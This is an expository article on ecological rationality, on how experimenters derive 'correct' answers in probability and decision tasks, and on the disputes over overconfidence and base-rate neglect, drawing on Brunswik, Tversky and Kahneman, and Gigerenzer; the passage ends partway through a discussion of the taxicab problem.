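# Ecological rationality and the "right answer" in judgement and decision experiments

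## How an experiment comes to have a right answer

Ecological rationality is the view that a way of judging or choosing is rational to the degree that it succeeds in the environment where a person uses it. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s, largely in reply to two decades of experiments in which people seemed to reason badly about probability, logic and risk. Unlike in most experiments on the mind, researchers in these experiments often had no record to check answers against. A memory researcher can compare a recalled word with the list the subject heard, but a researcher who asks for a probability must often first work out what a correct response would be. Evans (2014), in *Rationality and the illusion of choice*, calls this "norm-referencing" and finds that psychologists argue about rationality almost only in the fields that depend on it.

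The normative answer is the response that an experimenter counts as correct. The experimenter derives it from a formal theory and a set of assumptions about the task. The long dispute over human rationality is largely about those assumptions, some of which hold in the laboratory but not where people normally act. When an assumption fails in this way, a person who departs from the normative answer may have made a mistake, or may have given a good answer to the situation they usually face.

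### From a theory to a score

The experimenter starts by choosing a theory. This is usually classical logic for experiments with syllogisms or "if-then" statements, probability theory for degrees of belief, and expected utility theory for choices between gambles. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes classical logic as the study of conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Under expected utility theory, a rational person weights the value of each possible consequence by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total.

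The right answer also depends on assumptions about the task: which possibilities are open, how likely each one was beforehand, how the evidence reached the subject, and what the subject wants. For example, suppose one gamble has an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, and another has the same two outcomes but loses two times in three. The first brings in €5 on average and the second brings in nothing, so the normative answer is to prefer the first. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, which says that even this answer holds only if the person's aim is to make money.

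Once the theory and assumptions are set, the experimenter calculates the answer and compares it with people's responses. If the responses differ from it in a consistent direction, psychologists call the difference a bias. Whether a bias makes anyone irrational is a separate question. Evans accepts that people who neglect base rates in statistical problems make an error, but does not consider them irrational for failing at a calculation they were never taught.

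*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports a problem in which all these steps are easy to follow. Participants were told that about 45 babies are born each day in one hospital and about 15 in another, and were asked which hospital records more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies are boys. The theory is probability theory, and the main assumption is that each birth is an independent event with an even chance of a boy. On that assumption, the small hospital should record about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. Of 95 undergraduates, 53 answered "about the same" and only 21 chose the small hospital. The scoring is hard to dispute, because the small hospital would still record more such days if the true chance of a boy were 51 per cent.

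Problems in which people revise a belief in the light of evidence are more delicate. The formal standard for them is Bayes' rule, which has a simple form in terms of odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio is the likelihood divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

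An invented example shows how much the posterior depends on the prior. A warning light comes on in 80 per cent of cars with a failing fuel pump and in 20 per cent of cars with a sound one, so a lit warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. If half the cars towed to a garage have a failing pump, the prior is 0.50, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, and the posterior is 0.80. If one in twenty cars on the road has a failing pump, the prior odds are 1 to 19, the posterior odds are 4 to 19, and the posterior is 0.17.

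An experimenter who describes only the light, and treats the two states of the pump as equally likely, will score people's answers against 0.80. A driver who answers 0.20 then seems to have almost ignored the evidence, though that answer is nearly correct for the cars drivers actually encounter. Conversely, someone who has heard that only one pump in twenty fails, and still answers 0.80, has overstated the risk by more than four times. Both normative answers apply Bayes' rule correctly, so choosing between them requires knowing which prior is right.

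Tversky and Kahneman state the assumption in one of their problems. An urn holds balls of two colours, two-thirds of one and one-third of the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white; another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so the odds depend only on how many more red balls than white were drawn. The first sample has three more, which gives odds of 8 to 1, and the second has four more, which gives 16 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman write that these odds are correct "assuming equal prior probabilities". Most people think the five-ball sample is the stronger evidence. They would be wrong whatever the prior, because a different prior would multiply both odds by the same factor and the 20-ball sample would still give odds twice as high. A doubtful assumption can therefore undermine one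 normative answer to a problem, here the exact odds, without affecting another, here which sample is stronger evidence.

Their best-known test of prior probabilities avoids some of the difficulty by design. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The likelihood ratio of a sketch is unknown, but it should be the same for both sets of subjects, so it cancels when one compares them, and their odds should differ by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44. The two sets gave essentially the same judgements. The calculation assumes that the subjects believed the draw was random. Only then is the base rate, the frequency of a property in a stated population,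 also the right prior for the person described.

The right answer also depends on assumptions other than priors. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, define an optimal decision as one that does best on an explicit criterion, such as profit or number of errors, given certain assumptions about the environment and a stated span of time. Their example is the car maker Chrysler, which had just reported large losses. If a stable process produces the company's results, an extreme year is partly bad luck and one should predict a return towards the average. If the losses mean that the management and the market are getting worse, one should predict even larger losses. Statistical theory can produce either prediction, so the forecaster has to decide which kind of process is at work.

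Einhorn and Hogarth therefore argued that a gap between a model's answer and a person's can have several causes. The model may fit the task better than the person's understanding does, as most researchers in the field had assumed. The person may understand the task better than the modeller, or both may be wrong in different ways. Even agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, since model and person may share a mistake. Einhorn and Hogarth called it naive to judge people suboptimal without discussing the limits of optimal models. But they did not mean that bad models usually explain the gap, a caution that later critics have not always repeated.

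### Three research programmes

The early verdict on human judgement was favourable. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach published "Man as an Intuitive Statistician", a review of 110 articles reporting more than 160 experiments on how people estimate averages, variability, correlations and probabilities. They concluded that probability theory and statistics could be the basis for psychological models of human inference. This verdict rested partly on a kind of task devised by the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues, which Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) describe in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*. One bag holds 70 red and 30 blue poker chips and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss picks a bag. The subject sees 12 chips, one at a time, each put back before the next draw, and after every chip estimates the probability that the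 bag is the mostly red one.

The normative answer in this task is hard to dispute, because the coin fixes the prior at 0.50 and the contents of the bags fix the likelihoods. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Eight red chips and four blue ones therefore give odds of about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. Edwards found that people revised their estimates in the right direction and in an orderly way, but not far enough. He called them conservative but still thought of them as roughly Bayesian.

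Tversky and Kahneman rejected that picture. They began the heuristics and biases programme, which explains departures from normative answers by mental shortcuts (heuristics). People judge the probability that someone is an engineer by how much the person resembles an engineer (representativeness). They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). They estimate a quantity by adjusting, usually too little, from a starting number (anchoring). Tversky and Kahneman had already concluded in a 1972 article that man "is not Bayesian at all". Edwards had scored people by the same rule, so they shared a standard. Part of their disagreement may come from a change in method, from chips that subjects watched to problems that they read, as Lejarraga and Hertwig argue.

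The 1974 article describes heuristics as "highly economical and usually effective". But the psychologist McKenzie, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Cognition*, points out that the article contains many examples of heuristics failing and none of heuristics working. The method makes this likely, because researchers test whether people use a heuristic by looking for problems in which the heuristic and the normative theory lead to different answers, and anyone who uses the heuristic on such a problem will be wrong. These problems help researchers discover how people think, much as visual illusions help them study vision, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often people err because nobody chose them for being typical. Other researchers may have strengthened the impression of poor judgement through what they chose to cite. Morais and Hertwig, in *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*,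 cite a count of articles from 1972 to 1981 in which reports of poor performance were almost six times as likely to attract citations as reports of good performance.

Tversky and Kahneman did not think that obeying the probability calculus was enough for rationality. Their example is a gambler who expects tails after a run of heads. His probabilities may be consistent with one another, but they conflict with his belief that a coin has no memory. A rational judgement, they wrote, has to fit the whole of a person's beliefs, and they conceded that no simple formal procedure can check whether it does. If rationality depends on what else a person believes, then an experimenter who does not know what the subjects believe about the task cannot be sure that an odd answer is irrational.

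Ecological rationality has a different source in the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist. In 1955, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a kind of rationality that real organisms could manage, given their information, computing power and environments. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and the person's mental capacity as the other, and said that studying one blade alone would not explain how scissors cut. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, describes how his research group took up this idea in the 1990s, modelling simple heuristics and looking for the environments in which each one succeeds. He complains that whenever people's judgements disagreed with the norm, Tversky and Kahneman blamed the mind and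 never the norm. Gigerenzer writes as a self-declared combatant, and the passage about the gambler suggests that the two men saw more of the problem than he allows, though they did little to measure what their subjects believed.

Considering both the person and the environment does not automatically favour the subjects. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues state the principle as a match between a person's strategies and the structure of the environment. They connect it with the "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics, which show that any assumption a method relies on will mislead in some environment. This applies to an experimenter's model and equally to a habit that has served someone well for years.

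### Three claims that critics run together

When critics say that an apparent bias is not what it seems, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the answer scored as correct is wrong, because the experimenter applied the wrong theory or relied on an assumption that the subjects had no reason to share. On this reading, the subjects' response was correct, or at least defensible, in the laboratory itself. If nobody tells subjects how common failing fuel pumps are, there is no more reason to count 0.80 as the right answer than 0.17. Deciding such a case requires looking closely at the wording of the task and finding out what the subjects took for granted.

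Or they may mean that the scored answer is right for the laboratory but not for daily life. In 1960 Peter Wason told subjects that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and let them test other sets of three until they felt sure of the rule. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two", tested only sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and confidently announced it after hearing that each set fitted the rule. The rule was "any increasing numbers", so they were wrong under any interpretation of the task. But McKenzie describes a later analysis by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who showed that testing cases one expects to fit is more likely to expose a false hypothesis than testing cases one expects to fail, provided that the thing to be predicted is rare and the hypothesis is about as broad as the truth. Klayman and Ha argue that everyday hypotheses often meet both conditions,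 a claim that has to be tested by measurement outside the laboratory.

Critics may also accept that the answer is right and the response is an error, but argue that the error is harmless. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an extreme case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. To comply fully with the theory of subjective probability, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Falling short of the norm is sensible in this case, but other errors can do harm. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after a scolding for a rough one, and who concluded that praise is harmful. In fact, exceptional landings, good or bad, tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever the instructor does. The instructors'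 mistake could affect how they treated every trainee. Researchers can tell which errors are harmful only by measuring their consequences.

A critic cannot make all three claims about the same response, because an answer that was correct in the laboratory is not an error, harmless or otherwise. The claim about daily life also leads to a prediction that the other two do not. If a response comes from a habit suited to the usual environment, people should change it once they can see that the usual conditions do not hold, and McKenzie reports experiments in which people did. The next sections test these claims one assumption at a time, starting with the choice of questions.

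## Which questions are asked: representative sampling and overconfidence

Psychologists usually take some care over which people they test, because a result found with students may not hold for pensioners. In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that they should take the same care over the situations they test people in. If a result is meant to apply to ordinary life, the experiment should use a representative sample of the situations people meet there. Most of his colleagues ignored him or were hostile, but in the 1990s his argument became the basis of a serious challenge to overconfidence, a well-known bias in which people are too sure of what they know.

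### Brunswik's lens

People often need to know something they cannot observe. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail. The judge wants to know whether the defendant will abscond, but can see only cues, which are observable features that predict this imperfectly. These cues might include the defendant's age, the charge and any ties to the community. In Brunswik's diagram, lines spread out from the hidden fact to the cues and meet again at the judgement. Psychologists call it the lens model because the lines resemble light passing through a convex lens.

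Brunswik measured the validity of a cue by its correlation with the hidden property, and a person's achievement by the correlation, over a series of cases, between the person's judgements and the truth. Since the cues are imperfect, even someone who makes the best possible use of them will make mistakes. The cues also correlate with each other, so people can use one when another is missing. If the file contains nothing about a defendant's community ties, the judge may rely on age instead, believing that age and ties go together. Brunswik thought this substitution was central to how people cope with an uncertain world.

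The usual experimental method, systematic design, makes such substitution hard to study. In its most common form, the factorial design, the experimenter chooses a few values for each cue and presents every combination equally often. For example, a study of how people estimate the rent of flats might use floor areas of 25 and 150 square metres and either one room or six, which gives four kinds of flat in equal numbers. The correlation between area and number of rooms is then zero, though in any real city it is high, and a quarter of the flats have six rooms in 25 square metres, a combination that does not exist. Brunswik compared an experiment of this sort to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". Uncorrelated cues let experimenters measure the effect of each cue separately, but they also prevent people who have learned to infer area from rooms from doing so.

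His alternative was representative design, in which the experimenter samples situations from the environment to which the results are meant to apply. In a study of size perception he published in 1944, an experimenter accompanied a student on her daily routine over four weeks. The experimenter stopped her at 180 random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, contrast this with a size-perception experiment at the University of Constance in the 1980s. Hoffrage, then an undergraduate, put his chin on a rest, looked through two small holes into a dark box and compared white squares for half an hour.

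It is unclear whether the choice of method changes the results. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh cues in realistic and unrealistic cases. In one, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. Nine to eleven cues had a statistically significant effect on their ratings when they read 64 invented descriptions, but fewer than three did when they saw photographs of eight pigs. The experts may have used fewer cues for the photographs, but eight pigs are also too few for a statistical analysis to detect many effects. One other study used an equally strict comparison and found differences in the weight of two cues. Of the seven studies with looser comparisons, four found differences and three did not. The evidence that the choice of method matters is much stronger in studies of confidence.

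### A theory of confidence

In a typical experiment on confidence, researchers ask subjects which of two cities has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad. Each subject chooses one and states a confidence between 50 per cent, for a pure guess, and 100 per cent, for certainty. Researchers cannot check a single statement of confidence, because the answer is either right or wrong, so they pool many of them. People are well calibrated if they are right on 70 per cent of the answers they give with 70 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Overconfidence is their mean confidence minus the percentage of their answers that are correct.

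In many experiments, people were right only about 80 per cent of the time when they said they were certain, and about 75 per cent of the time when they said they were 90 per cent sure. Researchers tried to reduce this overconfidence with rewards, warnings and clearer instructions, but had little success. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed it to the questions. They began with a theory of how people answer questions such as whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger.

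The person first tries to answer from memory. Someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can say at once which city is larger, and will be 100 per cent confident. Simple deduction can also give the answer. For example, a driver who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL can conclude that P stands for Portugal. Memory is sometimes wrong, so the theory allows for some overconfidence in answers that people feel certain of.

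If memory does not settle the matter, the person thinks of the question as one of a larger set, the reference class. Here it might be all the cities in Germany. The reference class determines which cues are useful, and how useful they are. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German division. Gigerenzer and colleagues took all the West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and looked at every pair in which one city had a team and the other did not. The city with the team was larger in 91 per cent of these pairs. This percentage is the cue's validity, which they define as a proportion where Brunswik had used a correlation:

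validity = pairs in which the cue favours the right city ÷ pairs that the cue separates

The person goes through the cues, starting with the most valid, and stops at the first one that separates the two cities. Football doesn't separate Heidelberg and Bonn, because neither had a Bundesliga team. Nor does being a state capital or having a shorter number-plate code, but the person may eventually remember that Bonn was the capital of West Germany. The person then chooses the city that the cue favours and gives the cue's validity as their confidence, which would have been 91 per cent if football had separated the cities. If no cue separates them, the person guesses and gives a confidence of 50 per cent.

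This will produce good calibration only if people's sense of each cue's validity is roughly accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues call that a "bold assumption", and defend it with evidence that people keep track of frequencies with little effort. Calibration also depends on which pairs the experimenter asks about. Suppose the football cue separates 100 pairs and is right in 91 of them. Someone who answers all 100 with 91 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose a quiz writer uses the 9 pairs in which the cue is wrong and only 9 of the others. The same person, reasoning in the same way, will again say 91 per cent but get half the answers wrong, and so seem overconfident by 41 points.

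General-knowledge tests favour surprising questions. Quiz writers are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, a question nearly everyone gets wrong, than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. In 1991 Gigerenzer and colleagues could find no study of confidence in general knowledge that had drawn its questions at random from a defined reference class.

The theory also predicts how well people estimate their total score. When someone has answered 50 questions and has to estimate how many answers were right, the relevant reference class is earlier quizzes rather than German cities. People know from experience that quizzes contain tricky questions, so on a typical quiz they should be overconfident in their single answers but estimate their total accurately. If the questions are a random sample of city pairs, they should be well calibrated on single answers but underestimate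 their total, because they expect more tricky questions than the sample contains.

### Two experiments with German cities

To test these predictions, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and made questions from all 300 possible pairs. They took another 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Constance answered all 350 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

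The second experiment had 97 new students and 210 pairs from a new sample of 21 cities. This time the instructions stressed that 70 per cent of the answers a student gave with 70 per cent confidence, for example, should be correct. All figures in the table are percentages. The figures for estimated correct answers come from the students' guesses about how many answers in each block of 50 were correct. Only some of the students in the second experiment made these guesses.

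| Questions | Correct answers | Mean confidence | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general knowledge | 52.9 | 66.7 | about 51 |
| First experiment, random city pairs | 71.7 | 70.8 | about 53 |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 56.2 | 71.6 | 52.0 |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 75.3 | 78.1 | 63.5 |

Both predictions held. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were overconfident by about 14 and 15 points in the two experiments, but their estimates of how many they had answered correctly were nearly right. On the city questions, the overconfidence almost disappeared, and they badly underestimated how many they had answered correctly. In the first experiment, 71 of the 80 students did so. Warning half of the students about overconfidence did not change it, and neither did letting half the students in the second experiment give confidences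 below 50 per cent.

The students seem to have seen no conflict between their two kinds of judgement. In the second experiment, 67 of them estimated that some of the answers they had called certain were wrong. When asked about this afterwards, most said that they had been sure each time but knew that some answers must be wrong, and could not tell which.

Students were well calibrated on the city questions only on average. In the first experiment they were underconfident at low confidence levels and overconfident at high ones, and the two errors cancelled out. When they said they were certain, they were right 90.8 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were still overconfident on the city questions. Among students who used the full scale, overconfidence averaged 3.7 points, three times its standard error, so it was probably not due to chance.

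Gigerenzer and colleagues also had a more philosophical objection to calling overconfidence a bias. On the frequentist view, probability is a long-run frequency, so a probability for a single answer is meaningless and cannot be wrong. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that most experiments had explicitly told subjects to match their confidence to their expected accuracy. They added that a patient would be justifiably upset to learn that a surgeon who is "99% confident" is right only 75 per cent of the time. This is a good reply, but it does not answer the argument about sampling. A surgeon who is right in 99 per cent of ordinary cases might be right in only 75 per cent of cases that an examiner had chosen because they were deceptive.

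### Sampling or difficulty?

The selected general-knowledge questions were also much harder than the questions about randomly sampled cities. Psychologists already knew about the hard-easy effect: people are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and are often underconfident on very easy ones. The random sample of cities may have removed overconfidence just by making the test easier.

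As a check, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of their city questions to match the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and the students were overconfident on these too. This shows that the subject of cities does not itself prevent overconfidence. The check cannot separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because the researchers made the set harder by selecting questions that students had got wrong.

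Part of the hard-easy effect may come from the way researchers measure it. They use accuracy both to define which questions are hard and to calculate overconfidence, by subtracting it from confidence. If people have bad luck on a set of questions, the set will look harder and they will look more overconfident. The ends of the scale add to the problem. Someone who knows nothing about a subject should say 50 per cent every time, but on a scale that starts at 50, any error in reporting confidence can only be upwards. A hard test may therefore show overconfidence even in people who don't overestimate their knowledge.

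Some researchers have gone further and argued that overconfidence is entirely a regression effect caused by the random component in people's judgements. Harvey (1997) replied that they seem to be using "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. He concluded that no single theory explained everything that affects confidence.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that difficulty was the main cause. They cited two studies in which experimenters drew pairs of items at random and still found substantial overconfidence, on questions slightly harder than the German ones. One was by Varda Liberman, and the other was Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that people are overconfident when they predict recessions, diagnose illnesses or play in bridge tournaments, where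 no experimenter has picked misleading cases.

Other results are hard to explain by difficulty alone. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a 1987 study by David Ronis and Frank Yates, in which people got more answers wrong when predicting basketball games than on general-knowledge questions, but were less overconfident about the games. The games could not have been selected for surprising results, because they had not yet been played. In a study by Gideon Keren, people identified letters shown briefly or for longer. They were right 63.5 per cent of the time with the short exposure and 77.2 per cent with the long one, and showed no significant overconfidence with either. But another of Keren's visual tasks produced considerable underconfidence, which the theory of probabilistic mental models cannot explain.

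The broadest evidence comes from a 2000 review by Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson, which Hoffrage and Hertwig summarise. It covered 95 data sets with selected questions and 35 with randomly sampled ones. Overconfidence averaged 9 points for the selected questions and 1 point for the random ones, each with a margin of about 2 points. Differences in difficulty did not explain the gap. After the reviewers corrected for the ends of the scale and the double counting of accuracy, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared among the random sets. Juslin had developed a similar theory, so the reviewers were not neutral. But they had far more data than Griffin and Tversky, whose case for difficulty, according to Hoffrage and Hertwig, rested on three data points.

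A cleaner test would use two sets of questions, one hard and one easy, both sampled at random. Hoffrage (2011) describes two attempts in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*. The first used 100 pairs of German cities and 100 pairs of American ones, with matching population ranks, and 56 participants, mainly students at Constance. He expected the American pairs to be much harder for Germans, but participants got 75.7 per cent of the German pairs right and 76.0 per cent of the American pairs, so the experiment could not test the effect of difficulty.

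A possible explanation, suggested by one of Hoffrage's colleagues, is that the students had never heard of many American cities and could simply choose the one they recognised, which was usually larger. The result is also awkward for the theory in a way unrelated to difficulty. Mean confidence was 79.5 per cent for the German cities and 72.3 per cent for the American ones, so participants were slightly overconfident about the German cities and slightly underconfident about the American ones. Even with random sampling, knowing more about German cities had made them more confident but no more accurate.

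For the second attempt, Hoffrage drew pairs from a list of 286 famous people and asked 100 students at Salzburg either who was born earlier or who lived longer. Plato was obviously born before Einstein, but few people know which of them lived longer. This time the two sets of questions did differ in difficulty. Students got 73.5 per cent of the birth questions right and were overconfident by 3.3 points, compared with 57.1 per cent and 5.2 points for the age questions. Accuracy was therefore 16 points lower on the age questions, but overconfidence was only 2 points higher. The selected questions in the first German experiment were about as hard as the age questions, at 52.9 per cent correct, but produced nearly 14 points of overconfidence.

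Hoffrage published these results in 2011 but collected them in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so they are no newer than the dispute itself. Together with the 2000 review, they suggest that the selection of questions explains most of the average overconfidence on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. A few percentage points of overconfidence often remain after random sampling, and some studies with harder questions have found more. These findings do not show that doctors or investors are well calibrated, because the theory applies to quick answers about a familiar subject, and their decisions may be neither quick nor about something familiar.

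Sampling also affects hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one would have predicted it. Winman told people that Bulgaria had a higher life expectancy than Egypt, then asked which country they would have chosen without being told. With selected questions like this one, 14 of 20 people gave more correct answers in hindsight than in foresight, compared with 3 of 20 when the countries were randomly sampled.

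### How rarely researchers sample situations

Even researchers in Brunswik's tradition often did not use representative cases. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of how people combine cues, 74 of them from that tradition. Of these 74, 32 used real cases, and at least 12 of the 32 sampled the cases at random. The other 42 used made-up cases, which can still be representative if they preserve the natural correlations among the cues. Only 3 of the 42 (7 per cent) combined cues in a representative way. Another 33 (79 per cent) used a factorial design, and none of the 33 removed the unrealistic combinations. The figures for researchers outside the tradition were similar, with 77 per cent factorial and 13 per cent representative.

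Researchers probably neglected representative design partly because of the work involved, since they must first measure how the cues are distributed in the world and how they correlate. Another likely reason is that researchers in this tradition usually analyse judgements by multiple regression, which works best with few cues and low correlations among them, so their own textbooks advised them to simplify. Social pressure may also have contributed. Kenneth Hammond, Brunswik's student and main successor, admitted that he had neglected representative design partly for fear of becoming "isolated and ostracized". Of 43 textbooks on research methods that Dhami and colleagues examined, almost all stressed the need for a representative sample of people, but only 7 mentioned sampling the stimuli.

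Systematic design is still better for some purposes. Jörg Rieskamp and Hoffrage wanted to know which of eight strategies people use to pick the most profitable of four companies. When they drew the companies at random, any two strategies made the same choice 92 per cent of the time on average, and each strategy predicted between 79 and 83 per cent of people's choices, so the data could not separate them. They then selected groups of companies on which the strategies disagreed. Each strategy now predicted between 33 and 66 per cent of choices, a range wide enough to tell them apart. But anyone who saw only this second experiment would have thought that all the strategies described people badly. The problems that Tversky and Kahneman devised to reveal heuristics have the same limitation.

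### Sampled from what?

A random sample has to come from a defined set of cases, and it is often unclear what that set should be. Kahneman and Tversky asked what would count as a representative set of questions about geography, politics or baseball. Even for German cities, someone has to choose a minimum size.

The choice of reference class can change how overconfident people appear. Hoffrage and Hertwig reanalysed the German city data and found that the football cue is right in 90 per cent of the pairs it separates if the class includes all 65 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but in 65 per cent if it includes only the 16 with more than 300,000. A person who has learned the first figure and answers questions about the 16 largest cities will be overconfident by 25 percentage points on questions that this cue decides, even if the experimenter has drawn the pairs at random.

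Hoffrage had already seen something similar when he asked Austrian students which of two American cities was larger. One group of ten students compared cities drawn at random from those with more than 200,000 inhabitants. They got 72.3 per cent right with a mean confidence of 70.7 per cent, and so were slightly underconfident. Another ten compared cities drawn at random from those with more than 400,000. They got 61.5 per cent right with a mean confidence of 73.6 per cent, and so were overconfident by 12 points. The groups were small, but the difference was nearly as large in two further pairs of groups, for which Hoffrage controlled how often students recognised only one of the two cities. The students had presumably heard of more of the large cities, which made them more confident, but it is harder to tell which of two famous cities is larger.

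Both samples were random, so random sampling alone does not guarantee calibration. The experimenter also has to sample from the class on which the subjects' knowledge is based. Hoffrage and Hertwig say they do not know how to identify this class. Any sample that represents one class will be biased with respect to a larger or smaller one. Insurers face the same problem when they estimate a person's chance of dying within ten years, because the person belongs to many groups, defined by traits such as age, job and health, each with its own death rate. In a confidence experiment, a researcher who could choose the population cutoff after seeing the data could make overconfidence appear or disappear.

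Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest several partial solutions. A researcher can use every member of a small class, such as all the countries in Africa, or can create an artificial environment and control everything that subjects learn about it. A researcher can also measure what people encounter, for example by counting how often newspapers mention each city. Frankfurt probably comes up far more often than Zeulenroda, a small town that ranked 403rd in population, and a sample could reflect that. Or the questions can come from the subject's daily life, as they did when Brunswik had a student stopped at random moments and asked about whatever she was looking at.

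## Whose prior: base rates and what subjects already believe

An experiment can sample its questions fairly and still score the answers unfairly. In many experiments the researcher states a base rate and treats it as the subject's prior. Subjects often answer as if they had ignored the base rate, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Critics reply that the stated base rate is only one of the things a subject may know, and sometimes not the most relevant.

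### The taxicab problem

A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, in a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests him under the same conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, take 15 to 85 as the prior odds that the cab was blue. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of 0.41. The cab was therefore probably green, despite the witness. Most people disagree, and in many versions of the problem the median and most common answers were both 0.80, the witness's accuracy.

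The figure of 0.41 requires three assumptions beyond the numbers in the problem. The first is that a cab in an accident is as likely to be blue as any other cab in the city. The second is that the witness makes errors at the same rates on a street full of green cabs as in the court's test. The third is that "80 per cent" means the share of blue cabs that he calls blue, rather than the share of his "blue" reports that are correct.

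Someone who took the 80 per cent as the share of the witness's reports that were correct would answer 0.80 at once. But this reading can't be right, because fewer than 20 per cent of the city's cabs are blue. If four in five of his "blue" reports and four in five of his "green" reports were correct, at least 20 per cent of the cabs would have to be blue, since even if he always said "green", one cab in five would be blue.

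The assumption about error rates is easier to doubt. In 1983 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum analysed the problem with signal detection theory, which describes an observer who has a noisy impression and sets a threshold for reporting one thing rather than another. At night, blue cabs usually look bluer than green ones, but the impressions overlap. A witness who knows that most cabs are green will make fewer mistakes by saying "blue" only when the impression is strong. He will then miss more blue cabs but mistake far fewer green cabs for blue, so his report of a blue cab is better evidence.

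The answer to the cab problem can change considerably if the witness adjusts his threshold for saying "blue" to the base rate. Suppose that the court tested him with equal numbers of each colour, and that his impressions of each colour follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Accuracy of 80 per cent for both colours then puts the averages of the two distributions 1.68 standard deviations apart. If he moves his threshold to make as few errors as possible when 85 per cent of cabs are green, he will call 43 per cent of the blue cabs blue, and only 3 per cent of the green ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 4 to about 14, and the probability that the cab was blue is 0.71, compared with 0.41 if he does not adjust his threshold. The wording of the problem does not specify whether he does.

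Tversky and Kahneman also asked a separate group how likely the witness was to report a blue cab. The median answer was 0.15, which they scored as wrong, since a witness with fixed error rates would say "blue" 29 per cent of the time. A witness who set his threshold to match the proportion of blue cabs would say "blue" 15 per cent of the time, and on the same assumptions a cab he called blue would have a 59 per cent chance of being blue. It seems more likely, though, that people just repeated the figure they had read for blue cabs.

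### Cabs in the city and cabs in accidents

The philosopher Isaac Levi, also writing in 1983, objected to the choice of reference class. The calculation needs the share of blue cabs among cabs that have accidents, but the problem gives their share among cabs in the city. If blue cabs have *r* times as many accidents per cab as green ones, then

posterior odds = 4 × *r* × 15/85

If blue and green cabs have equal accident rates, the probability that the cab was blue, given the witness's report, is 0.41, but it rises to 0.59 if blue cabs have twice as many accidents per cab as green ones. In Levi's view, someone who knows nothing about the accident rates is not obliged to use 0.15 as the prior.

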